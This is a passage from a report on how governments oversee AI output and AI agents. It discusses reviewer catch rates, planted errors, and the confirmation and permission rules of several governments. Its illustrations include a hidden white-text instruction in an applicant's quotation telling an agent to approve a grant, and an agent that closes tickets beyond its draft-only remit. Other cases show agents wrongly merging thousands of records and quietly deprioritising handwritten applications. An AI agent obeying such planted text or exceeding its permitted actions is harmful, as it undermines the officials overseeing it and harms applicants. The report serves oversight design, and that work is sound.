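| Read in full 90 files that contain 8 of the 12 errors | 7.2 | 4.8 | 5 |
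| Read all 600 in full | 10.8 | 1.2 | 34 |

A quick look at every file catches more errors than a full reading of a random 90, as long as it finds at least one error in seven. Whether it does depends on the kind of error. In three minutes, a reviewer may notice that a letter names the wrong village, but will not discover that a 60-page file contains a second set of accounts. If most errors are omissions, the true number caught in the first row could be close to zero.

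Reading selected files matches the quick look only if the 90 selected contain two thirds of the errors, which requires a good way of predicting where the model goes wrong. The last row shows the staffing needed for the rule many institutions write, which tells staff to read the originals every time. If an institution sets this rule but provides five reviewers for work that needs 34, its staff will break it.

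### Testing and helping reviewers

An office can estimate its catch rate by planting errors. Someone alters a few outputs, for example by deleting a sentence about the accounts, and counts how many the reviewers report. If the office altered six files a day for 20 working days and reviewers caught 72 of the 120, the estimate would be 60%, give or take about nine percentage points. For a single reviewer with 24 altered files, the margin would be about 20 points, so the method can fairly judge an office but not rank its staff. Planted errors also give reviewers a reason to look, since one might turn up at any time. The office has to plant the kinds of errors the model makes and remove every one before a letter goes out. It could also vary the applicants' names to see whether reviewers miss errors more often when they hurt certain groups.

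Sampling approved files instead estimates how many errors remain after review. A reviewer who spent all day rereading approved files in full could cover 18. After 20 days the sample would be 360 files, about three of them wrong if five wrong files a day were getting through. This is too slow to protect individual applicants. It is useful mainly because it covers errors that nobody thought to plant, and because a few of those errors may share a cause.

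Blind second decisions, in which an official records a conclusion before seeing the model's, counter automation bias most directly. They work best for judgments that no single passage can settle, such as whether the association can manage the money. Green thought asking people for a preliminary decision was promising. Experiments cited in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) found that such interventions reduce over-reliance on AI but that users like them less than easier interfaces. An institution that chooses its tools by staff satisfaction would therefore tend to reject one of the better safeguards. Blind decisions are also slow, because each one takes the full 20 minutes.

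Links to source passages take much less effort and let reviewers find more errors in a three-minute check. Like the page references in OPM's hiring memorandum, however, they do not reveal omissions. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) tries to address this by showing reviewers probable omissions as well as claims that the transcript does not support. If software lists the omissions, reviewers depend on it to catch the errors they are least able to find themselves.

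Using one model to check another has the same weakness. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors across ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak did not count false alarms, which matter to an office that has three minutes to review each file.

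Pooling works well when the checkers make different mistakes. The formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows how much this matters. If one checker misses 20% of errors and another misses 30%, both will miss 6% (the product of the two) if their misses are independent. That share is lower if they tend to fail on different files, and can be as high as 20% if they tend to fail on the same ones. Earlier research cited in the paper found that models' errors are substantially correlated, and more so as models become more capable. A second model may therefore add less as both improve.

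Periodically processing files by hand keeps reviewers able to judge the model's work. If each of the five reviewers handled five files a week without the model, this would take 500 of the office's 9,000 weekly minutes. The reviewers would keep their sense of what a complete file contains, and the office would learn how often people make the same errors unaided. Without that comparison, the office can't tell whether the model's 2% error rate is bad.

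Instead of oversight rules, Green wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, that it was suitable and that evidence supported the planned form of human oversight. An office with a month of results from planted errors could come close to meeting that demand. Green also wanted the public to review and approve the agency's justification. Getting public approval for every summariser in a ministry would be slow, but it is reasonable to ask for the justification itself from an office that already cites human review as its main safeguard.

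### When errors become rare

Reviewers become less vigilant when errors are rare, so better models make their job harder in one respect. Suppose the error rate in the grants office falls from 2% to 0.2%, or about one wrong file a day. Each reviewer would then see a wrong file roughly every four working days, after some 500 correct ones, and the catch rate might drop from 60% to 20%.

Even so, only about one wrong file a day would get through, compared with nearly five before. Any model with an error rate below 0.8% would do better without review than the original model did with it. It would be a mistake to keep a worse model because reviewers stay more alert when checking its work.

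The paradox is still a problem for two reasons. First, institutions tend to use spare capacity. If the office responded to the better model by sending it 3,000 files a day, the model would make six errors and reviewers who caught 20% would miss nearly five of them. The office would then miss about as many errors as before, with only 36 seconds to review each file. Second, the remaining errors may be more serious. A model that no longer mistypes names may still misread an unusual set of accounts, and a reviewer who has found no errors for a week is less likely to notice.

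A sensible response is to review riskier files more often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving each decision becomes rubber-stamping as volume grows. It recommends individual approval only for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, and monitoring and reviews of overall performance for the rest. Some users already do something similar by instinct. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of the participants varied their checking according to the consequences of a mistake.

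At an error rate of 0.2%, with reviewers catching 90% of errors, the grants office would need about 185 hours of full reading to catch one error. That is too much time to spend on catching a wrong date in an acknowledgement letter. If the error would make a family lose its housing, a month of one person's work may well be worth it.

Matching the review rate to the risk requires knowing which files are risky, and software varies considerably in how well it identifies them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. For 600 files, that would mean reviewing 235 or 178, but the five reviewers can fully read only 90.

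The number of files that need a person can be higher still. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) tested software that applies written policies and sends difficult cases to people. According to the test's answer key, 453 of the 600 cases needed human review. The grants office would need five working days to read that many. The policies were written for the test and deliberately included many conflicts, so a real office should have fewer cases that need review. The version of the software with the most complete audit trail was much better at choosing which cases to send to a person than at deciding the cases, which it did correctly 53.8% of the time. A small model like the one tested may therefore be more useful for sorting files for review than for recommending outcomes.

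If reviewers read only the files flagged as risky, nobody sees the errors in files marked "low risk". The food benefits simulation suggests keeping some ordinary review alongside the AI's flags, since it can find errors in cases the AI did not flag. The combination did better than flags alone whether reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors or all of them. The grants office could read 70 files because of their risk and 20 at random, and change the split whenever the random files contain more errors than expected.

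## Permission for AI agents to act

A wrong summary does no harm while it waits for review. But once a grants office connects the model to its mail and case systems, an AI agent may send a wrong refusal before a reviewer can stop it. The reviewer can then only try to correct the mistake.

Rules for AI agents depend on what the agent may change and whether staff can undo the change. Staff can usually restore an altered record from an earlier version. They can take down a web page, but not the copies other people have made of it. They can recover a payment only if the recipient or a bank returns it, and they can't take back a letter that someone has read.

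Letting AI agents spend money also raises a legal problem. A Japanese government panel that first met at the Digital Agency on 24 November 2026 is considering who is responsible when an agent makes a contract, such as an order that exceeds the budget. The panel plans to set out its basic approach to regulation by the end of the year. For now, a ministry that lets an agent order office chairs may not know who would pay if the agent ordered too many.

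### Four ways to arrange a meeting

The meeting example in the Government of Canada's guide on agents has four levels, including the assistant that suggests times and the agent that makes the booking. The table shows all four.

| Level | What the system does | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Suggests several times | Chooses one and sends the invitations |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Proposes a time and drafts the invitation | Approves the draft |
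| 3. High autonomy | Books the meeting, logs its actions and notifies the user | Gives the instruction |
| 4. Adaptive autonomy | Watches for changes and proposes or makes new bookings within set limits | Sets the limits and handles exceptions |

The biggest change comes between Levels 2 and 3, because at Level 2 nothing enters anyone's calendar until a person agrees. But Level 2 already makes it easier to agree without thinking, because the person receives one proposed time instead of having to choose among several.

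At Level 4, a person gives the task once and the agent keeps acting on it. Someone might request the meeting on a Monday, and the agent might move it that Thursday night because Lisa's calendar has changed. Nobody approves that move, so the limits must already cover it. For example, the agent might be allowed to move each meeting only once. Otherwise, two agents managing different calendars could keep rescheduling the same meeting.

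The Canadian guide attaches no duties to the levels, which describe autonomy rather than danger. A Level 3 agent that books rooms, for example, is less worrying than a Level 2 agent that prepares million-dollar payments for a tired official to approve. The practical advice is based on two principles, bounded autonomy and recoverability.

### Bounded autonomy

Bounded autonomy means that an agent runs within tight, explicit limits on its data, tools, permissions and scope. The Government of Canada advises departments to label each agent with what it may do, such as "read only" or "draft only", and to show users a short list of what it can and cannot do.

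Agents should have read-only access by default where possible, which the guide says includes viewing and drafting. A team adds permission to edit, send or publish only for the steps that need it. In the grants office, the agent could read the association's accounts and draft the letter without access to outgoing mail. It would get that access for the last step and lose it afterwards.

Limits on an agent are more reliable when they are built into its account than when they are written in its instructions. Telling an agent not to send email makes it less likely to do so, but removing its account's permission to send email prevents it, unless someone finds a way round the permission. *英NCSC、AIエージェントのサイバーリスク管理を提言* (三村, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar view in its interim guidance on agents. The centre advises organisations not to rely only on the safety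 mechanisms inside a model, but also to isolate agents from other systems, give them minimal permissions and separate identities, monitor them around the clock, and have an emergency stop.

Each agent should have its own identity because an agent that works under an officer's login can do everything the officer can, and the log attributes all of it to the officer. Canada recommends separate identities, along with a named owner for each agent and a delegate for the owner's absences. When an owner leaves, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent. Otherwise, an agent that a retired official built to send a weekly report could go on sending it for years.

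Limits on an agent's actions also reduce the damage from instructions hidden in documents. In one of the Canadian case studies, a monitoring agent treats everything it reads as untrusted. It can take only a few actions, such as adding a tag, creating an alert or routing a document for review, and external sharing is off by default. Suppose the builder's quotation in the association's file contained a line of white text telling the agent to approve the grant. An agent with these limits might add a wrong tag or fail to create an alert, but it could not approve the grant.

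### When Canada wants a confirmation

The Government of Canada's guide advises teams to include a review or confirmation step whenever an agent's action changes the state of a system (e.g. "send, publish, approve, spend, update records"). The only exception is for actions that are "trivially reversible" and have a "demonstrably low" expected impact.

An agent can act without confirmation only if the action is both reversible and low-impact. Adding a tag to a document would normally qualify. Changing a file from "urgent" to "standard" takes one click to reverse, but it doesn't qualify if the delay could make someone lose a grant. An email acknowledging an application has very little impact, but staff can't unsend it, so on a literal reading it needs confirmation.

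The guide calls for a confirmation step in the design, but it doesn't require a separate click for every message. Approving each of 20,000 acknowledgements a year would seem excessive, since ordinary mail software has sent automatic replies for decades without individual approval. An officer could check the day's list of recipients and confirm the batch. A better solution may be to have ordinary software send a fixed text that an official has approved once, so that the agent can't make mistakes in the wording.

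"Demonstrably" means that the team that wants to skip the step must prove its case, and a developer's feeling that nobody will mind is not enough. "Trivially" is also a strict condition, since a change isn't trivially reversible if staff can undo it only by asking the IT department to restore last night's backup.

### Recoverability

Recoverability is the ability to stop an agent, undo its actions and restore a safe state. An office can have the ability to stop an agent without being able to undo its actions or restore a safe state. If someone stops an agent partway through sending 100 letters, 60 associations may have received letters while the case system shows only 40 as sent. An agent that restarted from those records would write to 20 associations twice.

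The Government of Canada recommends a stop control outside the agent and a log that the agent cannot change. Both follow from its advice to assume that agents, tools or credentials may eventually be compromised. An attacker who controls an agent could use it to delete evidence from a log it can edit, and a malfunctioning agent may fail to respond to a stop command that it has to carry out itself.

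The guide suggests that managers measure how well the controls work by tracking how long it takes to pause an agent, how long it takes to fix the problem and how many cases are affected. That number depends mostly on how fast the agent works and how long an error goes unnoticed. An agent that updates 50 records an hour can damage 350 in a seven-hour day. If the office limits it to 20 an hour and someone checks every two hours, it can damage at most 40 between checks. Staff have much less chance to notice errors when an agent runs overnight, so an office that can't afford a night shift might switch its agents off at five o'clock.

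Where staff cannot fully undo an action, the guide recommends previews, human approval and ways to correct the result, such as withdrawing a message or notifying the people affected. It also recommends a legal review to identify uses where agents would be inappropriate for this reason. A department may therefore have to do some tasks without an agent even if it has added an approval step.

### The agent that closed tickets

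The Canadian guide illustrates these principles with a case that appears to be invented for teaching. An agent sorts requests to a service desk, drafts replies and routes each case to the right employee. Its designers meant it only to draft replies, but during a surge in demand it begins closing tickets after drafting them, so some clients get incomplete service and employees have to reopen their cases.

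In the ticketing system, certain reply and routing actions automatically mark a ticket as "resolved" unless someone has explicitly prevented it, so the agent could close tickets without deciding to. The designers had considered the agent's actions but not what those actions would trigger in the other software.

The Government of Canada then describes the same agent with better preparation. It runs in draft-only mode, cannot send final replies or change a ticket's status, and has a short list of allowed actions. If it attempts an action such as closing a ticket, it is paused and the team is alerted. Staff have a one-click stop button and a tested method for reopening tickets. When the surge comes, the agent still triggers closures, but the team notices immediately and reopens the affected cases.

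An agent that cannot change a ticket's status should not have been able to close these tickets. The most likely explanation is again that the ticketing system closed them in response to an action on the allowed list. If so, the limit on the agent's permissions failed but the alarm and the reopening procedure worked, which is a good argument for having them as well as the limit. A team could also have found the problem before launch by trying each allowed action on a test ticket and checking everything that changed.

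Reopening a ticket may not fully repair the damage. If the system automatically told clients that their cases were closed, some may have given up or paid someone else for help. The office would need a list of everyone who received that message, and someone would have to write to tell them that their cases are open again.

### Approval before an action or supervision during it

The Australian Government's addendum on AI agents requires agencies to keep either a "human-in-the-loop" or a "human-on-the-loop". The first usually means that a person approves an action before it happens. The second means that a person watches the agent work and can step in.

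Supervision can work well for long processes. If an agent takes three hours to reformat 2,000 records, a supervisor who notices a mistake after five minutes can protect most of the records. Supervision is nearly useless for a single email, which is sent before anyone can object. The addendum partly addresses this by listing human intervention processes for irreversible or high-risk actions as part of oversight. But "intervention" could mean approving the email beforehand or responding to it afterwards, and only approval would help the association.

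The Australian Government also expects agencies to monitor the whole system, including agents and tools that belong to other organisations, and to assign a human to answer for decisions that agents make over several steps. This helps when one agent checks a file, another drafts the letter and a third sends it. Each may do its part correctly and the result may still be wrong, for example because the drafting agent used an address that the checking agent had marked as out of date.

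The addendum is particularly useful on memory. Some agents keep information between sessions, and a simple undo button can miss it. Suppose an agent notes that the association failed to send its accounts, and an officer later finds the accounts and corrects the file. If the note stays in the agent's memory, the agent may flag the association again next year. Agencies should therefore be able to audit and purge what an agent remembers. The addendum only recommends this, whereas it requires oversight.

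### Japan's two tools

Japan's rules start from how powerful a tool is and who may use it. On 20 October 2026, the Digital Agency began offering agents on Gennai and published a standard for their use. *政府職員18万人の生成AI「源内」、AIエージェント環境の提供を開始* (春夏冬, 2026) describes two tools with different access requirements.

Agent Chat carries out several tasks from one request and produces files or documents. Users must agree to a pop-up warning before using it. Gennai Kobo ("Gennai workshop"), planned for about December, will give an official a personal space for developing software. It can visit any website, run commands and link tens or hundreds of steps. Staff may use it only after they pass a knowledge check and an administrator confirms them.

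It makes sense to require more of people who use the more powerful tool. A pop-up is weak protection because most people have agreed to many of them without reading them. The knowledge check is better, but it tests only the user, not the tasks they will later give the agent.

The standard therefore adds rules for how staff use the tools. Staff must not copy AI output into official documents without checking it, and they should confirm important facts in primary sources and verify calculations by another method. When using Agent Chat, they should back up important files, limit the scope of an operation, confirm what the agent will do and check the result. Users of Gennai Kobo must not run a process they don't understand. If they notice something abnormal, they must stop at once and report it to an administrator.

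These rules suit files better than messages, because a backup can restore an overwritten spreadsheet but can't recall a letter sent to the wrong village. According to 春夏冬, the standard warns that using unchecked results for administrative decisions, notifications or external messages could affect people's rights.

Le Fil IA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the Japanese rules require human approval for important operations and have only two levels of risk, which users assess themselves. Software wrote this article and nobody read it before publication, so it needs some caution. The longer Japanese account by 春夏冬 doesn't mention two levels, but it describes a step where staff judge whether a use is likely to be high-risk and, if so, report its purpose, risks and safeguards to their ministry's chief AI officer. That step would sort uses into two groups, so the accounts are compatible.

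Letting users assess the risk has advantages. The official who handles flood relief knows better than a central office which spreadsheet people's payments depend on, and can assess a new task the same morning. But that official also wants the task done and would have to write a report after rating the risk "high". Because there are only two levels, a user who finds "high" too alarming for a moderately risky task can only choose "low".

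Japan may soon require staff to confirm certain actions by AI agents. 春夏冬 notes that the government is considering additions on agents' permissions to DS-920, which the Digital Agency labels "Normative" and which contains rules that government information systems must follow. A draft would have staff confirm irreversible operations such as money transfers. Users would still judge how risky their task is, but they could not classify a transfer as too minor to confirm.

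### Approving an agent that an official has built

Officials increasingly build their own agents by describing in ordinary language what they want. The UK Government's guidance on integrated agents treats this as a control problem, because an institution does not know which agents its staff have set up unless they report them. The guidance therefore calls for approval of the agent itself before it starts work.

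An official should have a business reason for using an agent and begin with simple, measurable and predictable tasks. The official validates the agent before it runs on live data and gets written approval from a manager or responsible officer before activating it. The agent is then listed in an inventory with a detailed description of what it does, and someone monitors and audits its behaviour.

According to the guidance, an institution may justifiably forbid an agent to send automatic reports to an email group, because the agent's builder cannot always know who belongs to the group. A report that went to six colleagues in March may also go to a contractor in June if the contractor has joined the group. The agent would then be disclosing information to an outsider, even though the builder did nothing wrong and the agent works as approved.

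Initial approval also becomes less informative if the supplier changes the model behind an agent, because the agent may then interpret the same instructions differently. Managers would detect this only by monitoring the agent. The UK Government says simple agents are less vulnerable to such changes.

Japan is encouraging staff to build agents on a larger scale. At a Digital Agency workshop in November, 34 officials from 27 organisations worked on prototypes for problems from their own work, alongside about 20 technical advisers from 11 companies. In May, the agency had set out plans for staff to turn their working knowledge into "skills", reusable procedures for agents that officials can share across ministries. Sharing a good skill could save hundreds of people the same afternoon's work, but mistakes would spread just as easily, so an inventory would need to show who uses a skill as well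 as who wrote it.

### The cyber agencies and Singapore

The cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published the guidance *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* in May 2026. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks, avoiding broad access and requiring a person to approve high-impact actions. The system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions count as high-impact.

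A common design lets the agent decide when to ask for help. Such an agent may handle ordinary uncertainty well, but an attacker who has planted a false instruction will try to get it to classify a payment as routine. If the payment system itself blocks every transfer that lacks an official's approval, the payment will need that approval however the agent classifies it.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in January 2026, is voluntary and addresses organisations in general. It proposes human approval for high-stakes actions and for irreversible ones such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. It also proposes approval when an agent behaves unusually, and lets users set their own thresholds, such as a maximum price for purchases.

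The trigger for unusual behaviour can catch problems that a list of actions can't. Opening a bank details page may be a normal part of processing a grant, but opening 300 of them in ten minutes probably isn't, even if the agent has permission to view each one. "Unusual" is hard to define before an office has much experience with the agent, since software set up using data from quiet weeks may also flag normal activity on a deadline day.

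### The last step of the grant file

The village association's application has reached the sixth step. A grants officer has decided on it, and an agent has to send the letter and update the record. This involves several actions, and staff can undo some more fully than others. The table uses the Government of Canada's rule on confirmation. The last two actions arise only if the officer approved the grant.

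| Action | Can staff undo it? | Confirmation under the Canadian guide |
|---|---|---|
| Save the letter as a draft | Yes | Not needed |
| Change the file's status to "decided" | Yes, unless the change sets off something else | Needed unless the team can show low impact |
| Email the letter | No, they can only correct it | Needed |
| Publish the award on the fund's website | Partly, as others may have copied it | Needed |
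| Pay the first instalment | Only if someone returns the money | Needed |

Changing a case's status is the action most likely to have unexpected effects. In many case systems, a status like "decided" could trigger other processes, such as an automatic notice to the applicant or a payment run. If it does, an agent that appears only to update a field can send a message or money, much as the service agent closed tickets when it seemed only to draft replies.

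An officer who approves a grant has not necessarily approved the letter that an agent writes about it. The officer may have approved £12,000 when the agent wrote £21,000, or the agent may have chosen the address of a different association with a similar name. A useful confirmation screen would show the final text, the recipient, the attachments and every change to the record. If the officer sees all of this when deciding on the grant, one confirmation is enough for both the grant and the letter, but if the agent writes the letter afterwards, the officer has to check it separately.

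When an agent records its actions also affects how easily staff can recover from a crash. The agent should record that it is about to send a letter, send it, and then record that it has done so. If the system crashes in between, staff will find an unfinished entry and can check the outgoing mail. If the agent records the letter only after sending it, a crash may leave staff unaware that the letter exists.

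Giving different parts of the work to different agents would be safer still. The agent that reads the association's papers is exposed to whatever outsiders have put in them, so it should not also control the mail. A separate program could accept only an application number, an outcome and an amount from the officer, and fill in a fixed letter. This program would be less flexible, unable to add a kind sentence about the roof for example, but nobody could trick it through a builder's quotation.

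### An email that nobody can unread

Emails are hard to classify as reversible or irreversible because staff can send a correction but cannot undo someone having read the original. How much this matters depends on what was wrong with the email.

If the agent sends the association another applicant's bank details, the disclosure is complete as soon as someone opens the message. Asking the association to delete it may limit the damage, but the office can never be sure that it has. If the agent wrongly tells the association that it has won, the harm depends on what the association does before the office corrects the mistake. A correction after ten minutes causes disappointment, but after ten days the association may already have signed a contract with a roofer.

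Being able to send a correction therefore doesn't make an email reversible for the purposes of the Government of Canada's exception. Singapore's framework is clearer because it names sending communications as an irreversible action. Under the Australian addendum, an agency has to work out for itself that sending an email is irreversible.

An office can make an agent's emails reversible by having the mail system hold each one for an hour, so that staff can cancel it before anyone outside sees it. The delay matters little for a grant decision that took three months. The hold helps only if the email is checked within the hour, for example by a second program that compares the amount in the email with the amount in the officer's decision.

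A flood warning delayed an hour for approval may be worse than one with a spelling mistake. For urgent messages like this, an institution might let an AI agent send a fixed text while a person on duty supervises, instead of requiring approval first. The decision would depend on the harm from waiting, which none of the approval rules measures very well.

### Four thousand small corrections

An agent can also do a lot of harm through actions that are each easy to undo. Suppose the grants office lets an agent tidy its records by correcting the spelling of village names and merging entries that appear to describe the same association. Each change is small and staff can reverse it in two minutes, so the office does not require confirmation.

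After six weeks, an officer notices that the agent has been merging associations that share a hall, such as a football club and a choir. It has changed 4,000 records. At two minutes each, checking and reversing them would take 133 hours, or about 22 working days at six hours a day. Restoring the database from a backup would be quicker, but it would also erase six weeks of staff work. Staff have meanwhile sent letters, recorded payments and made decisions based on the merged entries.

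Each of the agent's 4,000 changes was trivially reversible on the day the agent made it, but six weeks later the team could not undo them all. Whether Canada's exception covers such an agent depends on whether the team assesses each change separately or all of them together. The Government of Canada warns that a small mistake can escalate through mass emails and bulk updates, which is a reason to assess them together. Its rate limits also help but may not be enough, because 4,000 changes over 30 working days is only about 133 a day.

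A cumulative limit would work better. The agent could pause after its first 50 merges until someone has checked a sample, and the office could store each batch so that staff can undo it all at once. The interval between checks should be shorter than the time colleagues take to start relying on the changes. This might be a month for village names and an hour for payment details.

The order of a queue is harder to protect in this way. Suppose the fund assesses applications in the order an agent has arranged them and stops when the money runs out. The agent puts files with handwritten letters slightly lower because they take longer to read. Anyone could move a file back up, and no single placement amounts to a refusal. But when the money runs out in November, most of the applications at the bottom have handwritten letters, and reversing the order then changes nothing unless the fund finds more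 money. Confirming each placement would be absurd, so the office would have to check which kinds of files were being placed lower while it still had money to spend.

### Where the rules disagree

The documents all recommend that a person should keep control of serious actions, but they differ on when that person must approve them. The table applies each document to the refusal letter.

| Rules | When a person agrees | The association's refusal letter |
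|---|---|---|
| Government of Canada | Before an action that changes a system, with a narrow exception | An officer confirms it, alone or in a batch |
| Australian Government | Before the action, or by supervising it | The agency chooses, but needs a process for intervening if the action is irreversible or high-risk |
| Japan's Gennai standard | At suitable stages, and before unchecked output enters official documents | An official checks it first |
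| UK Government | Before someone activates the agent | A manager approves the agent, but not necessarily each letter |
| Allied cyber agencies | Before high-impact actions that designers have identified | Depends on the designers' list |
| Singapore | Before high-stakes or irreversible actions | Someone approves it, because sending is irreversible |

Some of the difference arises because the governments had different kinds of agent in mind. The British guidance is about officials who automate their own routine work, and asking a manager to approve every calendar entry would defeat the purpose of automating it. The guidance also rules out critical decisions without "human expert insight". But a refusal letter that only communicates a decision may not count as one, so a single approval of the agent could cover thousands of letters.

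The documents also differ in how binding they are. Canada's rule on confirmation is the most specific of the government rules, but it appears in an advisory guide. Australia's oversight requirement is mandatory, but an agency can meet it by supervising the agent. Whether a rule is mandatory is therefore a poor guide to which country is more likely to have a person look at the letter.

Requiring an official to approve every step is unrealistic. An agent in Gennai Kobo might take 200 steps on a task, and at 15 seconds each the approvals would take 50 minutes. Most of those steps would be searches, calculations and changes to the agent's own working files. If only four steps changed anything outside its workspace, approving those would take one minute, and the official would have a better chance of paying attention to each. This is the strongest practical argument for Canada's distinction between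 reading and changing.

A grants office could follow all six documents by combining their requirements. A manager would approve the agent before it started, the officer would confirm each refusal letter, and someone would monitor the total number of changes. Confirming each letter takes the most time. Staff will also most want to drop this step, since an officer who has confirmed 400 letters without changing a word will reasonably question whether it is still needed.

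## Widening permission in stages

An officer who has confirmed 400 letters without changing a word has some evidence that the agent writes good letters. The office could let the agent send the simplest ones without confirmation, and allow more if those go well. This is staged delegation, which widens a system's permissions in steps as evidence about its performance accumulates. Institutions have widened permissions considerably since 2023, but mostly for reasons other than such evidence.

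### What changed, and the reasons institutions gave

Institutions usually justify wider use by citing the work they want done. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027*, for example, presents AI as a way to free public servants from routine tasks so they can do more complex work. The table lists some of the main changes elsewhere, including two restrictions.

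| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | The UK government bars sensitive information from public chatbots | It has no oversight of the data afterwards |
| October 2024 | The European Commission gives its staff GPT@EC | Staff get an alternative to third-party products |
| April 2025 | The White House budget office replaces the 2024 memorandum on federal AI | Agencies should improve services with AI while keeping safeguards |
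| By October 2025 | A federal judge in New Jersey puts his ban on AI research and drafting in writing | An opinion from his court contained invented quotations |
| December 2025 | The Superior Court of Québec lets 22 judges try AI for research and drafts | Several judges already used such tools without oversight |
| June 2026 | Australia extends its technical standard to agents | Agencies need help to use more autonomous systems under human control |
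| August 2026 | The US personnel office explains when hiring tools are not high-impact | Agencies had been "overly cautious", and hiring was slow |
| October 2026 | Japan's Digital Agency releases an app that drafts parliamentary answers | Officials work on the answers late into the night |

None of these reasons is a measured gain in accuracy, even though better models are the obvious explanation for the trend. Many institutions could not have cited such a gain. Global Government Forum's *OECD urges governments to take ‘high-benefit, low-risk’ approach to AI* (2025) reports that most governments lack the processes to measure AI's benefits as a whole. OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that governments in 35 of 36 countries used AI in at least one area, and attributes the spread of pilots with little potential to scale to the difficulty of measuring AI's impact.

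The people who decide also have to understand the measurements. The City of Amsterdam tested more than 30 models in Dutch. For *From Values to Benchmarks*, Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of the city's staff about how they choose a model. The staff struggled to connect benchmark scores with their own use of a model, and even technical employees did not know the standard benchmarks. The city now converts the scores into ratings from 1 to 5. These are easier to read, but a manager still has to decide whether a 4 for factual accuracy is good enough for a letter about someone's rent.

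Better models have probably mattered more than the stated reasons for widening permission suggest, because they made wider permission worth asking for. Guidance for English judges in 2025 advised against using AI for legal analysis, but tied that advice to the chatbots then available. A year later, English courts were testing AI on chronologies and documents. An app for parliamentary answers would have been of little use with the models of early 2023.

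More secure tools best explain the changes in what information staff may enter, since they may give the same model more sensitive papers on a government platform than on a public website. The clear exception is Australia's decision to let staff enter routine official papers into public tools, although those tools are no more private than before.

Political pressure is easiest to see in North America. The American memorandum of 2025 has "Accelerating" in its title. Canada used its G7 presidency that year to secure commitments to faster adoption, according to the Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*. A Canadian policy notice also directs federal institutions to adopt an application called GCtranslate as their default AI-assisted translation tool, so staff there no longer need to ask whether they may translate with AI. The Federation of American Scientists'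 *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many US state leaders accept claims about AI's public benefit at face value and plan how to use a system before deciding whether to use it at all. Political pressure is hard to separate from workload, though, because an agency that takes 87 days to hire someone has a reason to want help even without pressure from the White House.

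Institutions have mostly responded to errors by adding checks where the errors occurred. After the two American judges withdrew their faulty decisions, both tightened the rules in their own chambers, while appeals courts went on using AI to check filings. In Québec, unsupervised use led to wider permission, presumably because a court can supervise a pilot better than it can supervise private use.

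The availability of secure tools and pressure to adopt language models therefore explain more of the recorded decisions to delegate than measured reliability does. Staged delegation would require institutions to start basing these decisions on measured reliability.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument for staged delegation has four steps: begin where harm is small, observe performance, infer reliability, and widen permission.

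The first step, starting with low-risk tasks, has the broadest support. The Australian Signals Directorate summarises its guidance with allied cyber agencies, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), as advice to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consulting firm Capgemini, recommends starting with workflows in which errors have few consequences and staff can reverse them. It also calls for early uses to show value within weeks, which excludes low-risk tasks that nobody needs done. The cyber agencies suggest that organisations consider abolishing some low-value processes, which may be less risky than giving them to an agent.

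Observing performance is hard because someone must know the right answer. The World Economic Forum recommends judging an agent against agreed examples, or "gold standards". For a letter, the standard could be a list of facts it must contain. Two experienced officers may disagree about a recommendation on a difficult application, so the office would first have to settle what counts as an error.

The third step, from a good record to a reliable agent, is a statistical inference with strict conditions, covered below.

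The last step does not follow automatically from the third. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines five levels of allowed autonomy by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume, regardless of what the agent can do. They run from "hands on", where a person calls the agent for each task, to "mind off", where the agent acts alone within authorised limits. According to the paper, most real applications will probably stay at the first three levels, where a person still gives instructions or supervises. An agent could draft perfect judgments and still have no permission to decide a case, because that function is reserved for people.

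*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) describes four stages, from assistance to "governed autonomy", and recommends basing progress through them on demonstrated reliability. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, the cyber agencies instead advise organisations to expand an agent's autonomy only as security controls mature. An office would do well to require both, because an agent that has written 3,000 correct letters may still be easy to trick with hidden instructions, and good security does not prevent an agent from writing bad letters.

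Practice appears to match the cautious end of this advice. OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 organisations, including developers, companies and government bodies. According to a Korean summary, *OECD, 25개 조직 인터뷰로 본 에이전틱 AI 도입 현황* (2026), none of them had given agents unlimited autonomy, and they commonly required a person to approve irreversible actions such as payments or deleting data. The researchers approached 74 organisations, and nine of the 25 that agreed were Japanese. The study relied on interviews and took no measurements, and organisations that used agents recklessly may have been less willing to take part.

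Governments have begun to work on the question together. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, September 2026) explains that the group formed because agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them. Its members expect agents to develop differently in each country, so a single sequence of permission stages for every country seems unlikely.

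Japan's plan also has stages, but they depend on who uses the agents. Seo (2026), in *Japan to Introduce Autonomous AI in 500 Central Government Tasks This Year*, relays a report that the Digital Agency would try agents on Gennai before other ministries did. The planned uses include budget requests, procurement plans and detection of duplicate grant applications. Starting with the agency's own staff is sensible, and it can probably fix problems faster than most ministries. But its staff know more about software than most officials and its files are different, so success there would be only moderate evidence that an agent could handle grants at the agriculture ministry.

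### Rules for promotion and demotion

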